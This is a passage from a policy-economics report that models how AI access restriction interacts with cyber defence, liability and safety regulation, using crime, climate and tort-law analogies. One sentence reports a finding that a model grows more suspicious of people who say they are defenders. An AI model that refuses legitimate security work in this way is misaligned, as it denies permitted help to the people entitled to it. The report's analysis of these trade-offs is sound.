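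In Landolt and colleagues' model, better AI for both sides does not help the defender much, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. When both move from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly change. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker has the model before it, the frequency falls to 0.26. Withholding the new model from both sides does not give the defender this lead. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is about 168 days. They took the success rates from a panel of simulated experts, but a head start remained the best policy in at least 80% of their random variations for each new model.

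They assume that the attacker stays one generation behind throughout the head start. This is close to what happened with Project Glasswing, where equivalent models arrived roughly four to six months later. Their other main assumption, that a single defender has full access and protects everything, is less realistic.

Commey relaxes this assumption by including coverage. At the baseline, selected defenders have a reach of 0.48, compared with 1.00 under open release, because independent maintainers know code, languages and local systems that a selected group does not. The window formula, with baseline inputs, gives the selected defenders a 72% chance of finishing before attackers catch up. If we loosely read 0.48 as the share of at-risk systems they reach, the window protects only about 35% of those systems. Selected access can replace broad access only if the chosen defenders cover most of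 what attackers can reach and deploy protection quickly.

Slow deployment also weakens the case for open release. In a variant of the model, defenders and sophisticated adversaries both need time to put released weights to use. Immediate release with safeguards then beats the defender-first window only if defenders are ready first.

OpenAI is trying to widen coverage through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. In August, it introduced two levels of access and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Vetting users in advance also avoids the problem Campbell and colleagues found, where a model becomes more suspicious of people who say they are defenders. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it added a stronger model in November, trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

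Defenders whom a developer is willing to admit can still lack the money or staff to use its model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* commits $1 billion in subsidised access, with priority for groups including water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI aims for them to use the money within six months. The subsidy lowers the price of the model, but a small water utility may have nobody to test and install patches. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the speed of writing and testing patches affects the success of attacks more than any other capability does.

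## How attackers and other defenders respond

In most of the calculations so far, only restriction changes the number of attacks. The phisher in the first illustration makes 800 attempts a year however well companies defend themselves. A real criminal would stop phishing if it lost money, or look for easier victims.

### When an attack stops paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if it brings more expected benefit than other uses of the same time and resources. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. In a simple version, an attack pays if

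qG > k + pF

where q is the chance of success, G the gain from a success, k the cost of trying, p the chance of punishment and F the cost of that punishment to the attacker. Restriction raises k, because the attacker has to work without the AI model or find a way around the restriction. Defence lowers q, and law enforcement raises p or F. (Liability can deter careless developers in a similar way.)

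Suppose a successful attempt earns the phisher $200,000. With a 2% success rate, the average attempt brings in $4,000. Each attempt costs $1,000, and a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to $100,000 adds another $1,000, so the expected profit is $2,000. Tripling the cost of an attempt, halving the success rate or tripling the expected punishment would each reduce that profit to zero. Once one of these measures has stopped the attacks, adding the other two prevents no further harm.

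Weaker measures may work only in combination. Suppose restriction raises the cost of an attempt by only $1,000, and defence lowers the success rate only to 1.4%. The table shows yearly harm when all phishers are alike and when some have better alternatives than others, in which case the number of attempts falls in proportion to the profit.

| Measures | Profit per attempt | Harm if phishers are alike | Harm if phishers differ |
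|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Restriction | $1,000 | $8.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Defence | $800 | $5.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Both | −$200 | 0 | 0 |

If phishers are alike, restriction alone cuts their profits but not their attacks. Adding restriction to defence ends the attacks, so the two measures are complements. If phishers differ, each measure alone drives many of them away, so the two are substitutes. The second case is probably the better default assumption, although a threat from a few similar criminal groups could be closer to the first.

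Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment deters more than its severity. If so, cyberattacks from countries that will not prosecute them are hard to deter, because the chance of punishment, p, is close to zero and only k and q remain.

### A race to find flaws

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who plans for the attacker's response. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing. Here the defender first chooses f, the rate at which it finds and fixes flaws in an AI system, and g, the rate at which it repairs a compromise after a successful attack. The attacker then chooses how much effort, a, to spend on finding a flaw, at a cost of c per unit. If the attacker finds the flaw first, it earns v per unit of time until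 the defender repairs the damage. (Majumdar and Chavan write m, μ and c_A for f, g and c.)

With effort in suitable units, the attacker's expected profit is

(v/g) × a/(a + f) − ca

The fraction is the chance of winning the race, and 1/g is the average length of a compromise. Even the first bit of effort loses money if

f × g ≥ v/c

so the defender can deter the attack by finding flaws faster, repairing compromises faster, or both. Below that threshold, the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(fgc/v).

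In one of their examples, v is 4, a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time, and f and g both start at 1. Raising f by one unit costs 0.6 and raising g by one unit costs 1.2. Their formulas then give these best plans:

| Attacker's cost, c | Finding, f | Repair, g | Chance of compromise | Extra defence spending | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 | 2.40 | 73% | 1.68 | 4.10 |
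| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 1.68 | 3.71 |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cost c is 4 or more, the defences already in place deter the attacker and no further spending is worthwhile. At the other extreme, when c is 0.125, deterrence would take 7.8 of extra spending. That is too expensive, so the defender does better to repair compromises quickly and accept many of them.

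Restriction raises c, because an attacker without the best AI model has to search harder for the same flaw. As c rises from 0.125 to 0.6, optimal defence spending rises by half. Finding flaws becomes more valuable because it can now make deterrence possible, while fast repair becomes less valuable because there are fewer compromises to repair. Above 0.6, the defender can spend less as c rises. Restriction and finding flaws are therefore complements when c is very low and substitutes once defence can deter attacks. Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers for illustration, so we cannot tell from them which case applies to any real system.

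Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender can eventually escape the race by fixing every flaw if the list of possible attacks is finite, testing always has some minimum chance of finding each open flaw, and fixed flaws stay fixed. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that every flaw has been fixed. But if new features keep adding possible attacks, some flaw may be open at any given time, and safety then depends on whether searching for it is worthwhile.

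If attacks are still worthwhile, AI could greatly increase their number. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many layers of defence would offset the increase. If each layer fails 43% of the time, fewer than three extra layers offset a tenfold rise in attempts. Defence might therefore easily replace a restriction that mainly limits the number of attempts. However, this result assumes that the layers fail independently, and AI-based defences may not.

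### Attackers who change their methods

Attackers may also switch to methods the defender cannot detect. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable method and an undetectable one that does irreversible damage. In their example, as detection spending rises from 0 to 4, the share of effort spent on the undetectable method rises from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm from that method rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

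They then ask how a defender should divide a budget B between detection, D, and what they call prevention. Total risk is

b × exp(−D) + λ(1 + δD) × exp(−2(B − D))

The first term is reversible harm, which detection reduces from its initial level b. The second is irreversible harm. It grows with the attacker's capability, λ, and with δ, the strength of the shift to undetectable methods, and prevention reduces it. The whole budget should go to prevention once λ reaches

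b × exp(2B) / (2 + δ)

When B, b and δ all equal 1, this threshold is about 2.46. At 1.5 times that capability, total risk is 1.50 if the defender spends all the money on prevention and 2.65 if the defender splits it equally.

Nagaraj and Lee use "prevention" to mean removing an organisation's own AI agents' ability to take irreversible actions. A bank, for example, might revoke an agent's credential or set a hard limit on its trades, so that an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot do the worst damage. This hardens the target but leaves the attacker's AI unchanged, so this report counts it as downstream defence. The theorem is about two kinds of defence, prevention and detection, and is not a reason to move money from defence to restriction. Restriction would lower λ in the model, which makes detection more worthwhile and prevention less so.

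The threshold also depends heavily on the budget. Doubling B to 2 raises the threshold from 2.46 to 18.2, so a richer defender should keep paying for detection against much more capable attackers. If detection does not push attackers towards other methods (δ = 0), the threshold is still only 3.7, so the result does not depend on attackers switching methods. The finding that detection increases irreversible harm assumes that the attacker's effort is fixed, whereas in Becker's model an attacker whose best method stops working may give up.

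Attackers also have more reason to target an AI model that many institutions rely on, because a single successful attack can harm all of them. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a profit-seeking criminal starts to prefer the shared model as a target once 36 institutions use it, while an attacker who mainly wants disruption prefers it once five do. A defence that everyone buys from the same supplier could attract attacks for the same reason.

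### Protection that sends attackers elsewhere

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compares window bars, which a thief can see from the street, with a safe, which the thief finds only after breaking in. Both reduce what the thief can take. The bars may also send the thief to a neighbour's house, which gives each household another reason to buy them. When every household protects itself, theft pays less and thieves steal less. A single household ignores this general deterrence because it contributes so little to it. Households therefore buy too little hidden protection for the good of victims as a group, and may buy too much or too little visible protection.

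To see what displacement means for restriction, suppose a gang attacks one of two firms each year and does 10 units of damage. If the firms are equally protected, each is equally likely to be attacked, so each expects to lose 5. Visible protection costs 4, and its only effect is to send the gang to the other firm if that firm has none.

Protection costs a firm 4 and cuts its expected loss by 5, from 5 to 0 if its rival is unprotected and from 10 to 5 if its rival is protected. Both firms therefore buy it. The gang still does 10 units of damage, and the firms have spent 8 on protection, so the total cost is 18. At a price of 6, neither firm would buy protection, and the total cost would be 10.

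Now suppose that restriction halves the chance of an attack. Protection at a price of 4 is no longer worthwhile, and the total cost falls to 5. Restriction therefore saves 13 when protection costs 4, but only 5 when it costs 6. It saves more when defence is cheaper because it also ends a wasteful race between the firms. High security spending is therefore a reason to maintain restriction here, rather than a sign that society can safely relax it.

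Society gains from displacement if a hospital's protection sends the gang to a shop that can close for a day without much harm. It could lose if programmes such as Project Glasswing protect large companies and attackers move on to small water utilities. The example also treats the whole loss as real damage, such as destroyed records. Shavell counts only the thieves' effort and the cost of precautions as social losses, and leaves out the stolen goods because the thief gains what the victim loses. By the same reasoning, a ransom payment is a transfer, but the disruption that comes with it is a social loss.

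### Protection that others rely on

Protection can also help people who did not pay for it. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter makes stealing any car riskier. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* found that LoJack was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, with no appreciable change in other crimes. In high-crime areas, an additional transmitter benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people bought LoJack.

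Suppose the two firms from the previous example use the same software library, and either can pay to fix it for both. If nobody fixes it, the gang still does 10 units of damage a year, 5 to each firm. At a price of 6, neither firm pays, because each would save only 5. At a price of 4, one firm pays and the other benefits for free. If restriction halves the chance of an attack, each firm expects to lose only 2.5, so neither pays at either price. The table compares both examples and leaves out the cost of restriction.

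| What protection does | Price | Total cost without restriction | Total cost with restriction | Saving from restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the gang to the other firm | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Sends the gang to the other firm | 4 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Protects both firms | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Protects both firms | 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

When protection helps both firms, cheaper defence removes the case for restriction. At a price of 4, restriction makes things worse, because it leaves some attacks in place and discourages the firms from stopping them. Better cooperation has a similar effect. If the firms could split the price of 6, they would fix the library, and restriction would save only 1 instead of 5. It may therefore be better to fund shared defences before deciding how much restriction society needs.

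In criminal law, *Optimal Law Enforcement and Victim Precaution* (Hylton, 1996) takes victims' precautions into account and finds that the best penalty for an intentional offence is lower than the victim's harm plus the state's enforcement cost would suggest. By analogy, a planner who sets the level of restriction without considering how victims will respond may set it too high.

Free-riding also occurs between countries. Ihori and McGuire find that when one ally supplies all of the protection and self-insurance for two countries, only the other ally is better off than it would be alone. If one ally supplies the protection and the other supplies the self-insurance, both gain. A country that restricts its own AI developers at great cost could likewise benefit countries that contribute nothing.

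A firm's protection is sometimes worth more when other firms are protected too. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, ask how an airline's incentive to check baggage depends on what other airlines do. An airline that checks its own passengers' bags may still receive a bomb in luggage transferred from another airline. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) show that identical firms often have two stable outcomes, one in which all of them invest in protection and one in which none do.

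For example, suppose a break-in would cost each of two linked firms 100. Each unprotected firm has a 50% chance of a direct break-in, which spreads to its partner 80% of the time. Protection costs 40 and stops direct break-ins but not those that spread from the partner. If the partner is protected, buying protection reduces a firm's expected loss by 50, which is more than the price. If the partner is unprotected, buying protection lowers the firm's chance of a break-in only from 70% to 40%, which reduces its expected loss by 30, less than the price. Both firms can therefore remain unprotected, with an expected loss of 70 each, although each would be better off if both paid 40 for protection.

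If the price of protection falls just below 30, each firm buys it whatever the other does, and their combined expected loss drops from 140 to zero, leaving no harm for restriction to prevent. Requiring just one firm to buy protection would have the same effect at the original price, because the other would then choose to buy it too.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion between institutions, coordination would not help, because each institution's best amount of prevention does not depend on what the others do. Each underinvests because it ignores the harm it could spread to others. In a simulated network of 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each, requiring every firm to buy the socially best amount of prevention reduced expected harm by 39.1%. Where a government can enforce such a requirement, the case for restriction should rest on the harm that remains after it, which is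 smaller than the harm under voluntary defence.

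## Uncertainty and timing in models of climate policy and medicine

Climate economists generally treat emission cuts and adaptation as substitutes, but Ingham and colleagues found an exception where emission cuts affect the cost of adapting. The AI-based adaptation in *Power Couple?* can be such a case. If energy costs hold back AI development, clean power both reduces emissions and makes AI-based adaptation cheaper. Worsening climate damage can then justify enough clean power to run AI without fossil fuels. But if the market value of more capable AI grows at least as fast as its energy use, developers expand on fossil power anyway. Worse damage then makes AI more valuable for adaptation and sustains emissions, which the paper calls the "adaptation trap".

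### AD-WITCH and the word "complement"

Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2011) conclude in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* that emission cuts and adaptation are complements, which seems to contradict Ingham and colleagues. Their model, AD-WITCH, combines a twelve-region model of the world economy with a climate model. They assume that governments agree to stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, then ask how much adaptation is worth adding. The table gives discounted costs for 2005–2100 in trillions of dollars.

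| | Adaptation only | Emission cuts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on emission cuts | 0 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Spending on adaptation | 7.4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Remaining damage | 36.5 | 36.1 | 29.6 |
| Total | 43.9 | 65.7 | 65.4 |

Adding adaptation to the emission cuts lowers the total cost by 0.4%. The saving comes late, and in 2030 and 2050 the combined plan still costs more per year than emission cuts alone. Poorer countries receive the saving, while the total cost for richer ones rises. Spending on emission cuts rises by 9%, because people who can adapt tolerate more damage and would emit more without the cuts, which makes the same target harder to meet.

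By "complements", Bosello and colleagues mean that combining adaptation with emission cuts is cheaper than emission cuts alone, which is close to the everyday sense of the word. This result is nearly guaranteed, because a planner who gains a second instrument can always leave it unused. The model cannot show whether cheaper adaptation would justify smaller emission cuts, because the target fixes how far emissions must fall. It does show that emission cuts halve the best amount of spending on adaptation, as one would expect of substitutes, and Bosello and colleagues themselves write of "mild substitutability". The abstract of the journal version, *Adaptation can help mitigation* (2013), calls the two "strategic complements rather than mutually exclusive". The disagreement with Ingham and colleagues is mostly about how each side defines the terms.

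The table also shows that adaptation alone would be far cheaper than meeting the target. The model's damage estimates leave out catastrophes and uncertainty, so the target has to be justified on grounds outside the model. Bosello and colleagues justify it by arguing that adaptation does almost nothing to limit warming, so only emission cuts make a climate catastrophe less likely. The target is therefore a proxy for a loss that adaptation cannot reduce. A rule against releasing any AI model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would work in the same way. Cheaper defence would reduce the remaining harm without loosening the rule.

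In AD-WITCH, emission cuts come first and most adaptation comes decades later. In 2030, the combined plan spends $1,149 billion on emission cuts and $6 billion on adaptation. Greenhouse gases accumulate and power plants last for decades, so today's cuts mainly prevent damage in the distant future, whereas sea walls and similar defences start to work about five years after the investment.

This order probably doesn't apply to AI. A developer can close a phisher's account in a minute, while a hospital may need years to replace its old software, so defence may have to start first. Misuse of a hosted model also leaves no stock that keeps causing harm after access ends. Released model weights are the exception, because copies spread and nobody can recall them.

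### The value of waiting

AD-WITCH's planner knows the future, but a planner who doesn't may gain by delaying a costly decision until more is known. Suppose a government can end a new kind of AI-enabled fraud with an irreversible restriction that costs 50. The fraud will cost 10 in the first year. After that, the government will learn whether later losses will total 90 or 10, which are equally likely.

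The expected loss is 60, so a government that had to make a permanent decision today would pay 50 to restrict. But if it waits a year, it loses 10 and then pays 50 in the severe case or 10 in the mild one, for an average total of 40. The *value of waiting* is the 10 saved. Glanemann (2014), in *The Optimal Climate Policy of Mitigation and Adaptation*, points out that irreversibility can be a reason to wait, because money spent on a policy can't be recovered, or a reason to act early, because some damage can't be reversed.

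In *Implications of a lowered damage trajectory for mitigation*, Strand (2014) uses the value of waiting to argue that adaptation and emission cuts can be complements. In the model, climate damage grows at a random rate and society can cut emissions only in one large step. Adaptation lowers the expected damage, which makes the step less urgent, but it also lowers the variance of the damage. With less uncertainty there is less to learn by waiting, so society has a reason to act sooner. This second effect can outweigh the first, making the two measures complements, if adaptation proportionally reduces the damage from a given change in the climate. Strand calls this reactive adaptation in an earlier version of the paper (Strand 2011). If adaptation instead shifts the whole growth path of damage downwards, the two are always substitutes.

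The fraud example suggests that this exception may be narrow. The table adds two possible defences. The first halves every loss. The second starts after the first year and has a high running cost, which the government could stop paying if it restricted the AI model.

| | Later cost, severe case | Later cost, mild case | Expected cost without restriction | Expected cost of waiting a year | Best decision |
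|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 | Wait |
| Defence that halves every loss | 45 | 5 | 30 | 30 | Never restrict |
| Defence with a high running cost | 60 | 34 | 57 | 52 | Restrict now |

Both defences lower the expected cost and narrow the gap between the two cases, but only the second leads the government to restrict earlier. The government was waiting because the threat might turn out too mild to justify restriction, and the second defence's running cost makes even the mild case expensive. If restriction ends all the losses, a defence that lowers costs in every case can only delay restriction.

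The government would also have been better off without the second defence, since it now pays 50 instead of 40. It would face this situation only if someone else had already committed it to that defence. Glanemann notes that Strand's model likewise takes adaptation as given.

In Glanemann's model, the planner decides on both emission cuts and adaptation. Cutting emissions means a single commitment to a 9% reduction, while the planner can start and stop investing in adaptation at will but cannot recover money already spent. When little adaptation is in place or pollution is high, the best plan is to adapt first and cut emissions only if damage gets worse. Accounting for the value of waiting favours adaptation more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. The result depends heavily on the assumption that adaptation is the more flexible measure, and some of the inputs, such as how much damage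 fluctuates, are close to guesses.

Defences differ in flexibility too. Felgenhauer and Webster (2014) divide adaptation into short-lived spending, committed investments, and smaller investments that can be upgraded later. They argue that upgradeable investments are valuable under uncertainty because they give some protection now and postpone the expensive commitment. In a hospital's computer security, a monitoring subscription is short-lived spending and a new network is a committed investment. A network that the hospital can later divide into sealed-off parts would be upgradeable.

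For AI, restriction is often the flexible measure. A provider can tighten the limits on a hosted model and loosen them a month later, so it gives up little by restricting while it learns. This could reverse Glanemann's order, with a temporary restriction first and the expensive defences once the threat is clearer.

### When release is the irreversible step

The irreversible step in Strand's model is the restriction, whereas with AI weights it is the release. Suppose that releasing a model's weights would bring a net benefit of 30 if the model is safe and a net loss of 20 if it is not, and that the two cases are equally likely. Releasing it now is worth 5 on average. If waiting a year reveals whether the model is safe but loses 4 in postponed benefits, waiting is worth 11 on average, because the developer then releases the model only if it is safe.

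Better defence reduces the loss in the bad case. If the loss falls to 10, releasing now is worth 10, so waiting is still slightly better. If it falls to 5, releasing now is worth 12.5 and the delay should end. Defence here makes release more attractive and reduces the gain from learning more. Both effects favour less restriction, whereas in Strand's model they oppose each other.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should handle such a decision when a company controls the technology. The company can scale the technology up but never down. It learns about the dangers by scaling up and by letting time pass, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It also cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success.

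They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator updates as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information. A company that stays below the cap does so because it wants to be able to stop if bad news comes, and that caution benefits society too. The speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later date.

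Koh and Sanguanmoo add that delay can give society time to reduce the harm, for instance through safety research or vaccines, and that the speed limit is still the best policy in that case. Their model doesn't determine how strict the limit should be for any real technology. That depends partly on how much people would learn from a year of waiting. If most dangers show up only in wide use, a very low limit would postpone the benefits, and people would learn little about the dangers.

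Climate planners may wait decades for better evidence, but AI developers seem to have far less time in which a delay can be useful, given the four to six months between Mythos Preview and its first equivalents.

### Prevention and cure

Many AI harms recur, so they don't fit a single choice between acting now and waiting. A hospital can suffer a break-in, recover, and suffer another. *Prevention and cure efforts both substitute and complement* (Hennessy, 2008) models a person who moves repeatedly between a good state and a bad one. Prevention lowers the chance of falling into the bad state, and cure raises the chance of leaving it.

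A simple version for the hospital shows how the two interact. Each month, working systems are compromised with probability p, and compromised systems are restored with probability q. A compromise costs L a month. The hospital spends u a month on prevention while its systems work and c a month on cure while they do not. Without discounting, the advantage of having working systems today is

G = (L + c − u) / (p + q)

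When its systems work, the hospital avoids L and c but pays u. The advantage of working systems is smaller when p or q is high, because the current state then matters for less time.

Prevention is worth G times the reduction it makes in p, and cure is worth G times the increase it makes in q. If cure becomes more expensive, G rises and the hospital should do more to prevent break-ins, as with substitutes. If prevention becomes more expensive, G falls because restored systems are costly to protect or will soon fail again, and the hospital should put less effort into cure, as with complements.

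To illustrate, let L be 10. Prevention halves p from 20% to 10%, and cure triples q from 20% to 60%.

| Price of prevention, u | Price of cure, c | Best plan | Share of time compromised | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.5 | Both | 14% | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | Cure only | 25% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 10.5 | Neither | 50% | 5.0 |

When cure becomes cheap, the hospital drops prevention and spends more time compromised, although its costs fall. Hennessy likewise finds that subsidising cure can make the bad state more common. The number of break-ins could therefore rise even when defence has improved.

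In the single-period models, a change in the price of one measure affected use of the other in the same direction, whichever measure's price changed. Here the directions differ because the hospital buys prevention and cure at different times. If we treat restriction as prevention and recovery as cure, cheaper recovery supports less restriction, but cheaper restriction supports more effort on recovery.

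This reasoning applies to ransomware and fraud, where victims usually recover and may be hit again, but not to a catastrophe without recovery, where q is zero. It also assumes that p doesn't depend on what other hospitals do, though a gang may attack more often if many of them drop prevention.

### The objection to numerical trade-offs

*Modelling the interaction between mitigation and adaptation for decision making* (Warren, Benzie and colleagues, 2012), a report by researchers from the Stockholm Environment Institute and several universities, questions whether models of this kind can guide policy at all. It calls the idea of an optimal trade-off potentially extremely misleading. The optimum depends on the discount rate, on how the modeller values losses in different places, and on very uncertain data, so it changes whenever the data improve. The limits of adaptation are also largely unknown.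 People cannot make up for a third degree of warming with "1°C of adaptation", because some ecosystems can hardly adapt at all.

They also argue that there is no single budget to divide. A steelmaker's spending on cleaner furnaces has almost no effect on what a water company can spend on preparing for drought. Klein, Watkiss and Benzie's policy brief for the institute, *Can 1C of climate change adaptation replace 1C of mitigation?*, adds that the results are most misleading when the models deal with extreme climate change.

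The objection is strong against numerical estimates. Modellers have even less data on AI than on climate policy, and the data go out of date faster. Unlike storms, attackers respond to defences, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's.

This objection is weaker against conclusions about direction. Separate budgets rule out a simple transfer of money, but not the cross effect, since a well-defended company gains less from a restriction whoever pays for it. Warren and colleagues call adaptation and emissions cuts complementary, but accept that if adaptation became cheaper, it would be rational to adapt more and cut emissions less. They also keep the optimal mix as a way to think through the implications of a choice. *The Economics of Climate Adaptation* (2024) warns of the opposite mistake, noting that policymakers have used uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

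Warren and colleagues recommend estimating the remaining risk for many combinations of emission cuts, adaptation and possible climates, rather than seeking an optimum. For AI, an analyst could do the same with levels of restriction, levels of defence and assumptions about attackers, and look for plans that work reasonably well under all of those assumptions.

Their report also divides the problem into three zones. Past emissions have already determined most of the warming until about 2040, so only adaptation can help with it. Beyond some unknown threshold, adaptation fails and only emission cuts help. Between these two zones, a mixture is worth considering. Capabilities in open-weight models that anyone can already download resemble the first zone, and irreducible losses resemble the second. Warren and colleagues warn that these two zones could overlap. For AI, an overlap would mean that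 a public capability can cause irreparable harm, and neither restriction nor defence would be enough.

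## Liability and safety regulation

In most of the models so far, a single planner chooses the amount of restriction. In practice the developer usually chooses it and pays for it, while other people suffer most of the harm it would prevent. A developer who ignores that harm will restrict too little. The law can make developers take it into account in two ways. *Safety regulation* sets rules that a developer must meet before release, such as a required test. *Liability* makes the developer pay compensation after its AI model has harmed someone. Under *strict liability* it pays whenever the model causes harm, and under *negligence* it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable.

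### What each does better

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety regulation on knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of being sued, and administrative cost. Liability leaves decisions about care to the people who carry out the risky activity, which is an advantage if they understand the risk better than a regulator. Regulation is better if they could not pay for the harm or would probably never be sued, because a safety rule binds them anyway. Liability is usually cheaper to run, since courts examine behaviour only after harm has occurred.

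Developers generally know their own models better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that someone whose bank password is stolen using AI may never learn that AI was involved. Harms such as election interference don't fit easily into a lawsuit, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Liability therefore suits harms with an identifiable victim and a traceable cause, such as when an AI agent deletes a company's files.

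A numerical example in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows how liability and regulation combine. An accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes it. Each person knows how much harm they could do, but the regulator knows only the range, so it sets one standard for everyone. Without liability, the best standard requires each person to spend $86.12 on care.

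| Injurer's assets | Chance of a suit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the best policy uses both a safety standard and liability. The standard makes people who would otherwise take very little care take more, and liability makes those who could do more harm go beyond the standard. In the last row, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so it adds nothing to the policy. The stronger liability is, the lower the best standard, so the two are substitutes in the economic sense.

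### A developer that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. They take too little care and engage in risky activities they should avoid.

Suppose an AI model has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion. Each unit of restriction, x, costs the developer $10 million a year, and x units divide the chance of disaster by 1 + x. The best level for society is x = 9, which costs $90 million a year and lowers the chance to 1%. Under strict liability, the developer compares the cost of restriction with the damages it expects to pay, and it cannot pay more than its assets.

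| Developer's assets | Restriction under strict liability | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Restriction under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 9 | 1.0% | $100 million | 9 |
| $3.6 billion | 5 | 1.7% | $167 million | 9 |
| $1.6 billion | 3 | 2.5% | $250 million | 3 |
| $0.4 billion | 1 | 5.0% | $500 million | 1 |
| $0.1 billion | 0 | 10.0% | $1,000 million | 0 |

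In this example, 1 + x is proportional to the square root of the developer's assets. A developer that could pay 4% of the harm takes a ninth of the right amount of care, and one that could pay 1% takes none. A low chance of a suit also reduces care. A developer with $10 billion that expects victims to win compensation 16% of the time takes as much care as one with $1.6 billion that expects them always to win.

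Negligence does better in the second row because it gives the developer a stronger incentive to take care. Under strict liability, more care only makes the developer less likely to owe damages, but under negligence, a developer that buys the required 9 units of care owes nothing. With this formula, the developer will buy them if its assets are at least a quarter of the harm.

Developers may also release models that cost society more than they earn. Under strict liability, the developer with $0.4 billion expects to pay $10 million a year for restriction and $20 million in compensation. It would therefore release a model that earns $50 million a year, even though restriction and expected harm together cost society $510 million. Negligence doesn't fully solve this problem even for rich developers, because those that take due care don't pay for the remaining $100 million of harm.

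A regulator could require 9 units of restriction regardless of the developer's assets. It could also require a minimum level of assets, a remedy that Shavell (2005) examines along with compulsory insurance. A minimum would keep out developers who have little to lose, but it could also keep out small developers whose models are worth the risk.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

Even a developer that can pay damages in full may choose the wrong amount of care if it doesn't know what a court will consider reasonable. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that this uncertainty can lead to too much or too little care under a negligence rule, and that a safety rule can correct the shortfall.

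If the developer with $10 billion expects the court to require either 8 or 10 units of care, with equal probability, it will buy 10. The last two units cost $20 million but save it $56 million in expected compensation, so a little uncertainty produces too much care. Greater uncertainty can have the opposite effect. Suppose the court's standard still averages 9 but follows an exponential distribution, in which low standards are most likely and very high ones are possible. Each extra unit of care then reduces the chance of liability by less, and the developer buys only about 8.1.

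A rule requiring at least 2.3 units of care would raise the developer's level to 9, even though it was already taking more than 2.3. The developer could then rule out a court standard below 2.3, so it would expect a higher standard on average. A rule requiring 9 units would raise its care to about 12. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that a safety rule used with negligence should be set lower than one used alone. If uncertainty is small and developers already take too much care, a binding rule makes the outcome worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the proof needs a mild extra assumption, for example that courts award the average harm and that the chance of an accident does not depend on the court's view of it.

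Kolstad and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether liability and regulation are substitutes or complements. Here they are substitutes in the economic sense, because liability lowers the best rule from 9 to 2.3, though they are complements in the everyday sense.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with great legal uncertainty, and AI now fits that description. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, or when a developer is responsible for a criminal's misuse of its model. States could differ on liability for misuse, as they do on the liability of gun makers. This uncertainty supports modest safety rules now, but they could become unnecessary as courts decide more cases and the uncertainty shrinks.

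The result also depends on how courts treat a developer that obeys the rule. In the United States, obeying a regulation is normally evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. If a legislature made it a complete defence, as some proposals for AI would, the developer would buy exactly 2.3 units, and expected harm would rise from $100 million to about $300 million a year. A rule that shields developers from suits therefore has to be as strict as a rule used without liability.

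### Developers who underestimate the risk

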